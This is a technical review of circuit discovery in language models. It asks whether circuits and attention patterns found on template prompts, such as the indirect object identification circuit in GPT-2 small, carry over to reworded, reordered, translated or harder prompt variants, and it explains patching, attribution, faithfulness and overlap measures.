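# Template prompts and varied prompts in circuit discovery: whether circuits and attention patterns carry over

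## Circuits, attention, MLP layers and the purpose of a prompt template

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of this work on language models consists of finding circuits, which are small subgraphs of a model's components and connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. To find a circuit, researchers pick a narrow task, write a few hundred prompts for it, and search for the components that the answer depends on.

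Researchers usually write the prompts for circuit discovery from a template, a fixed sentence frame with slots for names, places or numbers. The template makes measurements much easier, but a circuit found on prompts of one form may or may not be the one the model uses when the same task is worded differently. A single circuit might serve all variants of a task, or each template, or even each prompt, might have its own. It is also possible that circuits that look different implement the same mechanism.

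The field's standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their task is indirect object identification (IOI). A first clause introduces two people, a second clause repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the model should supply the other. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count this circuit among the studies that brought circuit research from image models to language models. The two names can come in either order:

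- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject. The last letter is the missing word, so the answer is "Mary" both times. GPT-2 small is good at this task. A model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Over 100,000 examples, this logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

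### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are nearly all the models in this literature. For each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token and its place in the text, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector h at position i after layer l is

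h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits for the next token. Since components only ever add to the stream, the input of a late component is a sum of everything that earlier components wrote. A researcher can therefore take one earlier contribution out of that sum and leave the others alone, and this is why it makes sense to speak of a connection between two components that may sit many layers apart.

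Attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each of twelve layers. A head at position i multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at position i and all earlier positions by another matrix to get keys. The score for reading from position j is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1, called the head's attention pattern. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

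Two more matrices determine what the head copies. The third matrix turns the vector at each position into a value, the head adds up the values in proportion to the attention weights, and the fourth matrix writes the sum into the stream at position i. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a head by two combined matrices, one for query and key and one for value and output. This report uses "attention control" to mean the query-key computation, which determines where a head attends. A head may copy names faithfully on every prompt and still help on some prompts and hurt on others, because it attends to the right name in some and the wrong name in others.

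An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the update f. It can use information from other positions only if attention heads have already moved it to this one. An MLP layer can thus turn a name into information about the person named, but it cannot by itself compare positions to find which name appears twice.

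### From patching to a circuit

Formally, the model is a directed graph G whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit C is a subgraph of G. To find which parts belong in C, researchers use activation patching, which needs a second, counterfactual prompt. This prompt differs as little as possible from the original but has a different correct answer. For the ABBA sentence above, it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The following example of the procedure uses invented numbers.

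1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". Say it is 3.5.
2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store what every component writes at every position.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, such as one head at the last position, with its stored output. Everything downstream recomputes.
4. Read off the logit difference again. If it has dropped to 2.0, the effect of the patch is −1.5, and the head was passing on something that depends on which name came twice.

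If the logit difference stays at 3.5, the head may have done the same thing on both prompts, or other components may have made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues saw such compensation when they switched off the three heads that copy the answer to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

The two prompts are nearly the same, since both are in English, call for a name and mention a store. Components that handle these shared features write much the same output on either prompt, so overwriting them changes little, and the remaining effects come from the part of the computation that distinguishes Mary's role from John's. Setting outputs to zero doesn't control for the shared features. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones. They instead replaced outputs with averages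 over sentences containing three unrelated names, none repeated. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) change only the repeated name, replacing it with a random third one. Both designs loosen the definition of a counterfactual slightly, because they remove the cue without pointing to the other name.

The same procedure works for a single connection. The researcher overwrites the sender's contribution only in the sum that one receiver takes as input. But a run for every connection is expensive, with around ten thousand connections in GPT-2 small and around a million in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. For a connection from u to v, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write it as

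effect ≈ (z\*(u) − z(u)) · ∇(v) M

Here z(u) is the sender's output on the original prompt, z\*(u) is its output on the counterfactual, and ∇(v) M is the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference M changes as the receiver's input changes. The method multiplies the change in the sender's output by this gradient to estimate the change in M. One backward pass gives the gradients for all receivers.

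A slope at a single point can mislead. Suppose the sender's output changes by −2 between the prompts, and the slope at the original prompt is only 0.1, because the softmax there has already put nearly all its weight on one token and small changes no longer matter. EAP returns −0.2, though a full patch might do far more. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, correct for this with integrated gradients, and their method, EAP-IG, is now in wide use. It feeds the model a series of inputs that move in equal steps from the counterfactual prompt's embeddings to the original's, and averages the slopes:

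effect ≈ (z\*(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) × Σ ∇(v) M(x\* + (k/m)(x − x\*)), for k = 1 to m

with x and x\* the embeddings of the two prompts, and m = 5 steps in their work. If the five slopes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their mean is 0.5 and the estimate becomes −1.0, five times the figure from EAP.

This estimate is the attribution score of one connection on one prompt. To build a circuit, researchers average each connection's scores over all the prompts and keep the connections that rank highest. Some fix the circuit's size in advance, for instance at the top 5% of connections, while others add connections until the circuit reproduces a set share of the model's behaviour, commonly 80%. Keeping only the top-ranked connections can leave a component with no path to the output, so Hanna and colleagues also tried a greedy method that starts at the output and works backwards, each time adding the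 best-scoring connection that leads into the circuit so far.

Much of the later disagreement comes from the averaging step. A connection that scores 1.0 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same average, 0.5, as one that scores 0.5 on all of them.

### Faithfulness and overlap

Once a circuit is in hand, the obvious test is to patch everything outside it with counterfactual activations and see how much of the behaviour survives. Researchers call the surviving share faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao use the formula

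f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference between the correct and the counterfactual answer, G the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every component carries counterfactual activations. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit −0.5 and the circuit 2.7. Then f = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8.

f can be below 0 or above 1. If the circuit scores 3.9, f is 4.4 / 4.0 = 1.1. A circuit that leaves out components that work against the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, which attend to the right name and then lower its logit. A circuit that scores below the empty baseline has a negative f, so a score of −0.9 gives f = −0.1.

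Whether an f of 1.1 is better or worse than 1.0 depends on the purpose. For this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, split faithfulness into two measures, both taken over a range of circuit sizes. The first is the area under the curve of f, so higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, so an f above 1 counts as an error. If f is 0.6, 1.2 and 1.0 at three equally spaced sizes, the first measure is about 0.93 and the second is 0.2. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the first for finding circuits that make the model do well at the task, and the second for explaining everything the model does, including bad behaviour. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method may score worse on the second measure for correctly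 including harmful components in the circuit, because they lower f.

Definitions also differ between studies, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reached 87% of the model's performance, but they divided the circuit's score by the full model's score without subtracting a baseline. Haklay and colleagues do the same. In the example above, this method gives 2.7 / 3.5, or 0.77, while the formula with a baseline gives 0.8. The gap widens as the empty circuit's score moves away from zero.

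Researchers compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, or edge overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits that each have 100 connections and share 60 of them have 140 distinct connections in total, so the index is 60 / 140 = 0.43. Each circuit shares more than half its connections with the other, though 0.43 may look low. By chance, two circuits that each held a random 5% of a model's connections would have an expected index of about 0.03.

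Overlap is weak evidence of shared function, however. The index gives the same weight to a connection that carries most of the answer and one that was barely included. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP and EAP-IG with circuits that earlier researchers had found by direct patching. Both kinds overlapped heavily with the earlier circuits, but the EAP circuits were less faithful. They recommend comparing mechanisms by faithfulness. To apply this across prompts, one can test whether a circuit transfers by finding it on one set of prompts and measuring f on another.

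### What a template supplies

All of this is simplest when the prompts come from one template, most obviously because their tokens line up. If every prompt has the frame of the ABBA sentence above, and every name, place and object is one token long, then token 2 is always the indirect object, token 4 the first mention of the subject and token 10 the second. Wang and colleagues chose one-token words for this reason, from a list of 100 first names and hand-made lists of 20 common words for places and objects. A dataset is templatic if tokens at the same position play the same role in every prompt, and non-templatic otherwise.

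The template also makes counterfactuals easy to build. Patching puts the stored output for token 10 of one prompt into token 10 of another, so the two prompts must have the same length and layout. In a template, the researcher can create a matched pair by swapping one single-token name for another. In free text, a two-token replacement shifts every later token by one position, and the patch then puts the activations for "gave" where those for "a" should go. For arithmetic, Rai, Geva and Yao rely on layout alone when they pair "10 + 50 =" with "27 + 13 =", since the numbers in the two prompts are unrelated.

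Finally, a template makes it meaningful to average a head's output at a given position, such as token 4, if that token is the subject in every prompt. Wang and colleagues used fifteen templates, in both name orders. Because the grammatical role of a given position changes from template to template, they computed the averages for their patches within each template.

The two IOI prompts at the start show most clearly what goes wrong otherwise. They have the same fourteen tokens and differ only in the order of "Mary" and "John" in the first clause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head copies names to the output, and that its attribution score is +2.0 for what it copies from the indirect object and −1.6 for what it copies from the first mention of the subject, where positive means helpful.

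| | Token 2 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA prompt | Mary, +2.0 | John, −1.6 |
| BABA prompt | John, −1.6 | Mary, +2.0 |
| Average by position | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The head behaves identically on both prompts, with an average score by role of +2.0 for the indirect object and −1.6 for the subject. Averaging by position hides nearly all of this behavior. The head then looks almost inactive, and its small remaining effect seems to be the same for both names.

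Averaging attention patterns by position also misleads when prompts differ in length. One of the fifteen templates gives "After the lunch, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is token 5 and the prompt ends at token 17. If a head at the end of the prompt puts 0.9 of its attention on the indirect object, both here and in the ABBA prompt, then averaging the two final tokens' attention weights by position gives 0.45 on token 2 and 0.45 on token 5, as if the head divided its attention between two places. No prompt in the set produced this pattern. Token 2 is "the" in the lunch prompt, and token 5 is "went" in the ABBA prompt.

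By this standard, even the original IOI dataset is templatic only within one template and one name order. Haklay and colleagues call its arrangement "partial alignment". Wang and colleagues chose by hand five single-token roles that occur in all the templates, such as the indirect object and the final token, and described their circuit in terms of those roles. Other workarounds include summing scores over positions and labelling spans of text by role, but each has drawbacks.

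A template guarantees that positions correspond across prompts, so an average over the prompts could describe a shared computation if there is one. The model may still process the prompts differently, and Rai, Geva and Yao object that the usual workflow includes no test for this. It averages over all the prompts and can return only one circuit.

### Four kinds of variation

A prompt can change in several ways while the task stays the same, and a circuit might keep working after one change but fail after another. Rai, Geva and Yao built 32 variants of four tasks and sorted them by domain, syntax and complexity. Their syntax group includes changes in both phrasing and order, which are worth separating.

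Content words fill the template's slots, such as Anna in place of Mary or a school in place of the store. Every templatic dataset varies them, so every circuit found on one is already an average over such changes. The most extreme changes of this kind alter the type of thing that fills the slot. For example, Rai, Geva and Yao replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", which adds tokens and turns the answer into a letter.

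Changing the wording alters the template itself. Another IOI template involves no giving: two people have a long argument, and afterwards one of them "said to" the other. For addition, the variants range from "10 + 50 =" to "Question: How much is 20 plus 40? Answer:". It is hard to change only the wording. Rai, Geva and Yao include a passive IOI prompt, in which John "was given" a drink "by" someone, and describe the roles of giver and recipient as preserved. But the answer is still "Mary", who is now the giver instead of the recipient. The active and passive prompts share a cruder rule, which is to complete the sentence with the name that has appeared only once.

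The order of roles can change while the wording stays the same, as it does between ABBA and BABA. In a task called entity binding, changing a single token is enough. The prompt lists eight objects in eight lettered boxes and ends "Box E contains the". Changing E to H in that ending moves the answer from the first object in the list to the second. So to keep each role in the same position, a template must fix which item the prompt asks about as well as the wording.

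Complexity is the number of things the model has to keep apart, such as three people instead of two, or eight boxes instead of two. Increasing it risks comparing a task the model can do with one it can't. Rai, Geva and Yao measured GPT-2 small's accuracy at 98.8% on two-person ABBA prompts, 60.8% with three people, and 68.4% on prompts with an added filler sentence, "Mary was talking on the phone". The filler makes the prompt longer, but it also mentions Mary a second time, so the rule of choosing the name that appears only once no longer picks her out. If the circuit from the plain prompts fails on these harder ones, the model may have switched to another mechanism, or it may have no reliable mechanism for them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got all three kinds of prompt right every time, which makes it the safer model for testing this kind of change.

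## The view that one circuit serves a task across its prompt variants

Researchers who expect reuse think a language model runs one general procedure for a task such as IOI, whatever the wording. If they are right, a circuit found on one template explains how the model does the task on every variant. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the ideal case. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled each task in its own way, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

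A claim that a model reuses a circuit across prompt variants can be about the attention heads, the connections between them, or the algorithm. The same heads may be connected differently on two sets of prompts, and the model may follow the same algorithm on both sets using different heads. Evidence for one of these claims therefore doesn't settle the others, and the studies below differ in which one they support.

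### The IOI algorithm

Wang and colleagues summarise the IOI circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names in the prompt, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads carry out these steps as follows.

1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction Heads get the same information by a detour. Previous Token Heads have already copied "John" into the position of the next word, "went", and the Induction Heads look for a word that once followed "John".
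2. At the final token, "to", four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They pass on what the first group of heads wrote there, and this changes the queries of the heads in the last step so that they attend less to "John".
3. Three Name Mover Heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. With "John" suppressed, "Mary" gets most of their attention, 0.59 on average, and so "Mary" becomes the output.

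The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The remaining two classes are the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and the Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when researchers switch off the regular Name Mover Heads.

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first mention, and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues traced the position information to its source by patching the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Patches that changed the position information lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Patches from prompts that repeated a different name in the same place produced less than 8% of that drop.

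The algorithm needs only two names, one of which appears twice. None of its three steps refers to a store, a drink or an act of giving. The heads that implement it seem equally general. The Duplicate Token Heads attend to earlier copies of a token even in sequences of random tokens. For the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. A circuit built from such parts should work in any sentence with the right pattern of names, which is the main reason to expect it to carry over to other templates.

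The algorithm also predicts that the model will fail when both names occur twice, because the second step then discards both and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The extra sentence alone does not explain the errors, because the error rate was only 0.4% when it named "John" instead of "Mary". The model does get worse where the algorithm has no answer, but it still favors the right name more than three times out of four, while a model that had discarded both names could only guess.

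### Prompts that repeat both names

Nainani and colleagues took up this puzzle and ran the circuit itself on such prompts, which Wang and colleagues had not done. They wrote 200 prompts for each of three conditions:

- Base IOI: the usual prompt, in which John and Mary go to the store and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to"
- DoubleIO: the same, with "Mary was happy." between the two clauses
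- TripleIO: the same again, with "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." in between

The answer is always "Mary". The table gives average logit differences for the full model, the circuit Wang and colleagues found, and the new circuits Nainani and colleagues then looked for on the two variants.

| | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
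| Original circuit divided by model | 0.90 | 1.29 | 2.59 |
| New circuit | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| New circuit divided by model | – | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Nainani and colleagues describe the original circuit's accuracy as near-perfect on both variants, and put the full model's at about 89% on DoubleIO. They get the 89% by converting the average logit difference into a probability. The same conversion gives about 77% for the model on TripleIO, and 94% on DoubleIO and 96% on TripleIO for the circuit. These figures can differ somewhat from accuracy measured by counting correct answers. For ordinary prompts, the conversion gives 97%, while the counted accuracy is 99.3%.

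The circuit therefore does well on prompts that its own algorithm can't solve, and on TripleIO it does far better than the full model. Most of its heads also attend to the relevant token about as much on the variants as on the base prompts, with shifts typically no larger than 0.05. In the full model, several heads, including the Name Movers, shift more. At first sight, these results strongly support reuse.

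Nainani and colleagues found an explanation, which they call S2 Hacking, that removes most of that support. S2 is the second mention of the subject, here the second "John". In the original prompts it is the only repeated name, so it is the only token from which the circuit has paths into the heads that detect repetition. The faithfulness test overwrites everything outside the circuit, including whatever the second "Mary" in a DoubleIO prompt would have sent to those heads. The circuit then receives a signal that "John" is repeated but no signal that "Mary" is, so it suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary". S2 is the wrong answer by definition, so the test procedure itself makes the circuit suppress the name it should.

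The attention of individual heads fits this account. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 and Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same contrast. Two other S-Inhibition Heads, 7.3 and 7.9, already attend much more to "John" in the full model, which may be why the model still gets most of these prompts right.

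A circuit is supposed to explain a model, so it should do badly where the model does badly. On TripleIO, the full model's logit difference is about a third of its usual value but the circuit's has not dropped, so the circuit leaves out whatever makes these prompts hard. A rule that just excluded the giver's name would score even higher and explain nothing about GPT-2. The original circuit's scores on the variants are therefore evidence that it is incomplete there, and they don't show that the model uses it unchanged.

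Average scores can hide the same problem on ordinary prompts, where GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes that a circuit can match its average without reproducing any of them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore searches for components to add to a reference circuit so that it gives the wrong name where the model does and the right name elsewhere. The search uses 60,000 IOI prompts, 640 of which the model gets wrong, and gives the errors as much total weight as the correct answers. The study then checks the extended circuit on another 26,000 prompts, which include 225 errors. Matching the model's errors as well as its correct answers is a stricter requirement than faithfulness on average, and a circuit that did well only because of S2 Hacking would fail it.

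### Circuits found afresh on the variants

The new circuits in the same work are better evidence for reuse. Nainani and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching, which patches single connections instead of whole heads, on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. The Name Mover Heads with the largest direct effect on the answer were the ones from the original circuit, and no other head had a large enough effect to be included. The S-Inhibition Heads and the heads that detect repetition were also the same.

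The new circuits keep all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit, but they also add connections. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10, which carry information from the second "Mary" into the Duplicate Token Heads and Previous Token Heads. The TripleIO circuit has these and another 10 from the third "Mary". The edge overlap with the original circuit is therefore 92% (110/120) for DoubleIO and 85% (110/130) for TripleIO. The added connections lead the S-Inhibition Heads to suppress "Mary" too. This makes the circuit worse at the task, which brings it closer to the full model.

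Nainani and colleagues claim that the model reuses every head and every connection in the old circuit for these prompts. The overlap figures probably overstate this reuse a little, because the search for extra connections started from the old circuit and restored paths to it, so it couldn't reveal whether an old connection had become useless. The finding that the same heads matter most is better supported, since they patched every head in the model to establish it.

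Reuse of the algorithm is more doubtful. The rule "discard any name that occurs twice" would discard both names in a DoubleIO prompt, so the model must be doing something more to select one. Nainani and colleagues looked for where this happens and found that both the model and the new circuit do better when the indirect object comes first in the prompt. They suggest that the selection happens in Previous Token Head 2.2, which gives most of its attention to whichever name came first. It is unclear how this would help. In the original circuit, information from the Previous Token Heads leads to a name being suppressed, so extra attention to the indirect object should make the model less likely to output it. They leave the details to later work.

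Each variant adds a short sentence to a familiar template and keeps the ending "gave a drink to". The variants therefore show more about what happens when the pattern of names changes than about what happens when the same pattern is worded differently.

### The same heads in a different task

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task with no obvious resemblance to it. Each Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then lists three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one. GPT-2 small is poor at this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it has an IOI circuit with the same kinds of heads as GPT-2 small's.

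Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage of path patching and found that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain 32 different heads between them and share 25, or 78%. In both tasks, heads that detect repetition find the earlier mention of a word (the person's name or the object asked about), and Mover Heads at the end of the circuit copy one of the candidates. The seven heads that differ act between these two stages. IOI uses three inhibition heads, which steer the Mover Heads away from the wrong name, and one negative mover head. Colored Objects uses three "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the question and steer the Mover Heads towards the right color. When they stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colors would give.

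GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts correctly. Its answer is always one of the three colors on the table, so the Mover Heads evidently don't reliably select the right one. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts but spread their attention across both right and wrong colors. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to put half their attention on each of the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

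The gain in accuracy is not surprising, because the researchers pointed the heads at the wrong answers. A head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to will help if it is directed to the wrong colors, and the negative mover head seems to do only that. The effect on the Mover Heads downstream is more informative. After the change, they attended less to the wrong colors, by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer about tripled. This is expected from the IOI circuit, so the connection between inhibition heads and Mover Heads exists in this task too, although the model doesn't make good use of it. The result is evidence that the model reuses the connection as well as the heads.

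Merullo and colleagues report some limits to their finding. They chose Colored Objects because it appeared to need a strategy similar to IOI's. In preliminary work on two other tasks, predicting a larger number and naming a country's capital, they found virtually no overlap with the IOI circuit. When they patched heads to the logits in the larger GPT-2 models, Large and XL, they saw no clear overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, although Mover Heads seemed to play a part in both.

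Their 78% also counts only attention heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits that include MLP layers, in models such as Gemma 2 2B, and finds that the vast majority of the components two tasks' circuits share are MLP layers. Attention heads appear mainly in the parts specific to one task. Each MLP layer counts as a single component, so two circuits can easily share many MLP layers without computing anything similar. High overlap is better evidence of a shared mechanism when the shared components are heads with a known function, as in the comparison of IOI with Colored Objects.

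### Reuse over training and across model sizes

If the IOI algorithm is the natural solution to the task, models should arrive at it more than once. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for it in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 published snapshots from its training on 300 billion tokens. They used EAP-IG to find the circuits and required each one to reach 80% of the full model's performance.

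Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance did not drop. To test whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured what share of each step's effect came from the expected kind of head. For example, they compared the effect of disabling the S-Inhibition Heads' input to the Name Movers with that of disabling all input to the Name Movers. Once a circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly constant and were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The same held in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the smallest model never learned the task.

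The models use different heads to carry out a similar algorithm, though some parts of it differ. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no Duplicate Token Heads, while those of the larger models do. Copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of words that came earlier in the prompt, suppress the correct name in GPT-2 small but the wrong one in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied a few simple tasks in one family of models, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

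The study's 70 IOI prompts came from Wang and colleagues' generator, so it doesn't test a change of wording either. It does show that the heads in a circuit can change during training while the algorithm stays the same, so a low overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that they work differently.

### Reuse across languages

Translation changes every word of a prompt but can leave the task intact, so it is a useful test of this view. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) translated the fifteen IOI templates into Chinese and compared the heads that BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, uses in each language. They counted how often each head was active over 50 prompts per language, and the counts for English and Chinese IOI had a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between English IOI and an English past-tense task was 0.48, so a good part of the 0.72 may come from heads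 active in almost any task. Path patching gave more specific evidence by showing that the shared heads had the same functions in both languages.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of the same architecture that was trained separately. The two circuits have much the same steps. Because the models share no heads, only the algorithm can be the same, as with the Pythia models. The overlap was partial where languages differ in grammar. English, unlike Chinese, marks the past tense on the verb. On a past-tense task, Qwen2-0.5B, a model from Alibaba, used largely the same heads in both languages but needed additional components for English, including a head that promotes past-tense forms and some of the MLP layers.

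Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families. They patched one head at a time, recorded its effect on the verb form, and correlated the resulting maps of important heads between languages. The maps were similar among languages that mark person and number on the verb, and less similar between those languages and ones that don't. English falls between the two groups and most closely resembles the first in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. Heads that were important in two languages also tended to have similar attention patterns in both.

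These results support reuse of heads, with two reservations. The main comparison uses the size of each head's effect but not its sign, so a head that helps in one language and hurts in another counts as a match. Also, all the prompts follow one frame ("Conjugation of the verb … in present tense:"), adapted to each language. Gidi and colleagues chose it to keep positions aligned, though it makes the prompts somewhat less natural. A shared head may also receive different input in each language. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that for IOI in four languages, the signals that reach the same heads are often specific to the language.

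### Rewording the prompt

The studies so far changed the pattern of names, the task, the model or the language. Two studies from 2026 address the question of templates more directly, because they keep the task and language the same and change how the prompt presents the task.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate texts, for example on whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. As a check on its main results, it rewords the instruction in the rating prompt and traces the circuit again in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On the task about whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for the original and reworded prompts, each made up of the 200 top-ranked edges, have an edge overlap of 74.9%. Circuits traced from different halves of the same data overlap by 65–70%, so the new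 wording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of data would. Circuits for different rating tasks overlap by 24–49%, and random ones by at most 5%.

This is the clearest evidence that connections can carry over to a paraphrased prompt, and it comes from models many times larger than GPT-2 small. But the paraphrase is mild. It changes the instruction around the texts and, in a stricter version, the field labels too, but the prompt is still a form with the same parts.

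*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) makes a larger change, from instruction prompts to another style of prompting. It finds that, on average, 73% of what it calls the lexical task heads for a given task are common to both styles. They also produce the same output in both styles, and different output in other tasks. The claim covers the heads and their outputs, not the connections between them. The count includes only heads that are consistently active when the model answers correctly, so it does little to explain why one phrasing succeeds and another fails.

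*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), however, reports that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different templates of the same task, including IOI. The conflict with other recent results could come partly from what each study counts, since the circuits for two templates may share most of their heads but differ in many connections. Only a transfer test can show how much these differences affect the model's answer.

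## The view that each template or prompt has its own circuit

The opposing view is that a model may use different mechanisms for two prompts that a person would call the same task. A circuit averaged over many prompts would then combine several mechanisms and might describe none of them well. Some researchers expect a separate circuit for each template. Others, such as Franco and colleagues, start from single prompts and ask which of them belong to one family.

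The argument for separate circuits starts from a weakness in the evidence for reuse. Faithfulness and the ranking of connections are both averaged over prompts, so they can't show whether the model did the same thing on every prompt.

### Worst cases within one template

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) were among the first to look beyond a circuit's average performance. They took three published circuits and searched for the prompts on which each did worst. One was the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Another, in the same model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number above 41. The third, in a small attention-only model, predicts the name of the next parameter in the description of a Python function. Each task had one template, and only the words in its slots changed.

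They compared the circuit's probabilities for the next token with the model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability that the circuit gives it. D is 0 if the two agree on every token. If the model gave a token a probability of 100% and the circuit gave it 1%, D would be about 4.6. For each task, they ran 1,000 prompts with 1,000 counterfactuals each, or a million combinations.

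| Divergence | IOI | Python parameters | Greater year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

The prompts on which the IOI circuit did worst often had a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active in romantic ones. The dataset has only eight objects, so others might cause failures too. The year circuit matched the model much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

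They also calculated how many samples such a test needs. With about 1,050 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile lies above the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. This bounds how bad the circuit is on 99% of inputs, though the worst input may not be in the sample.

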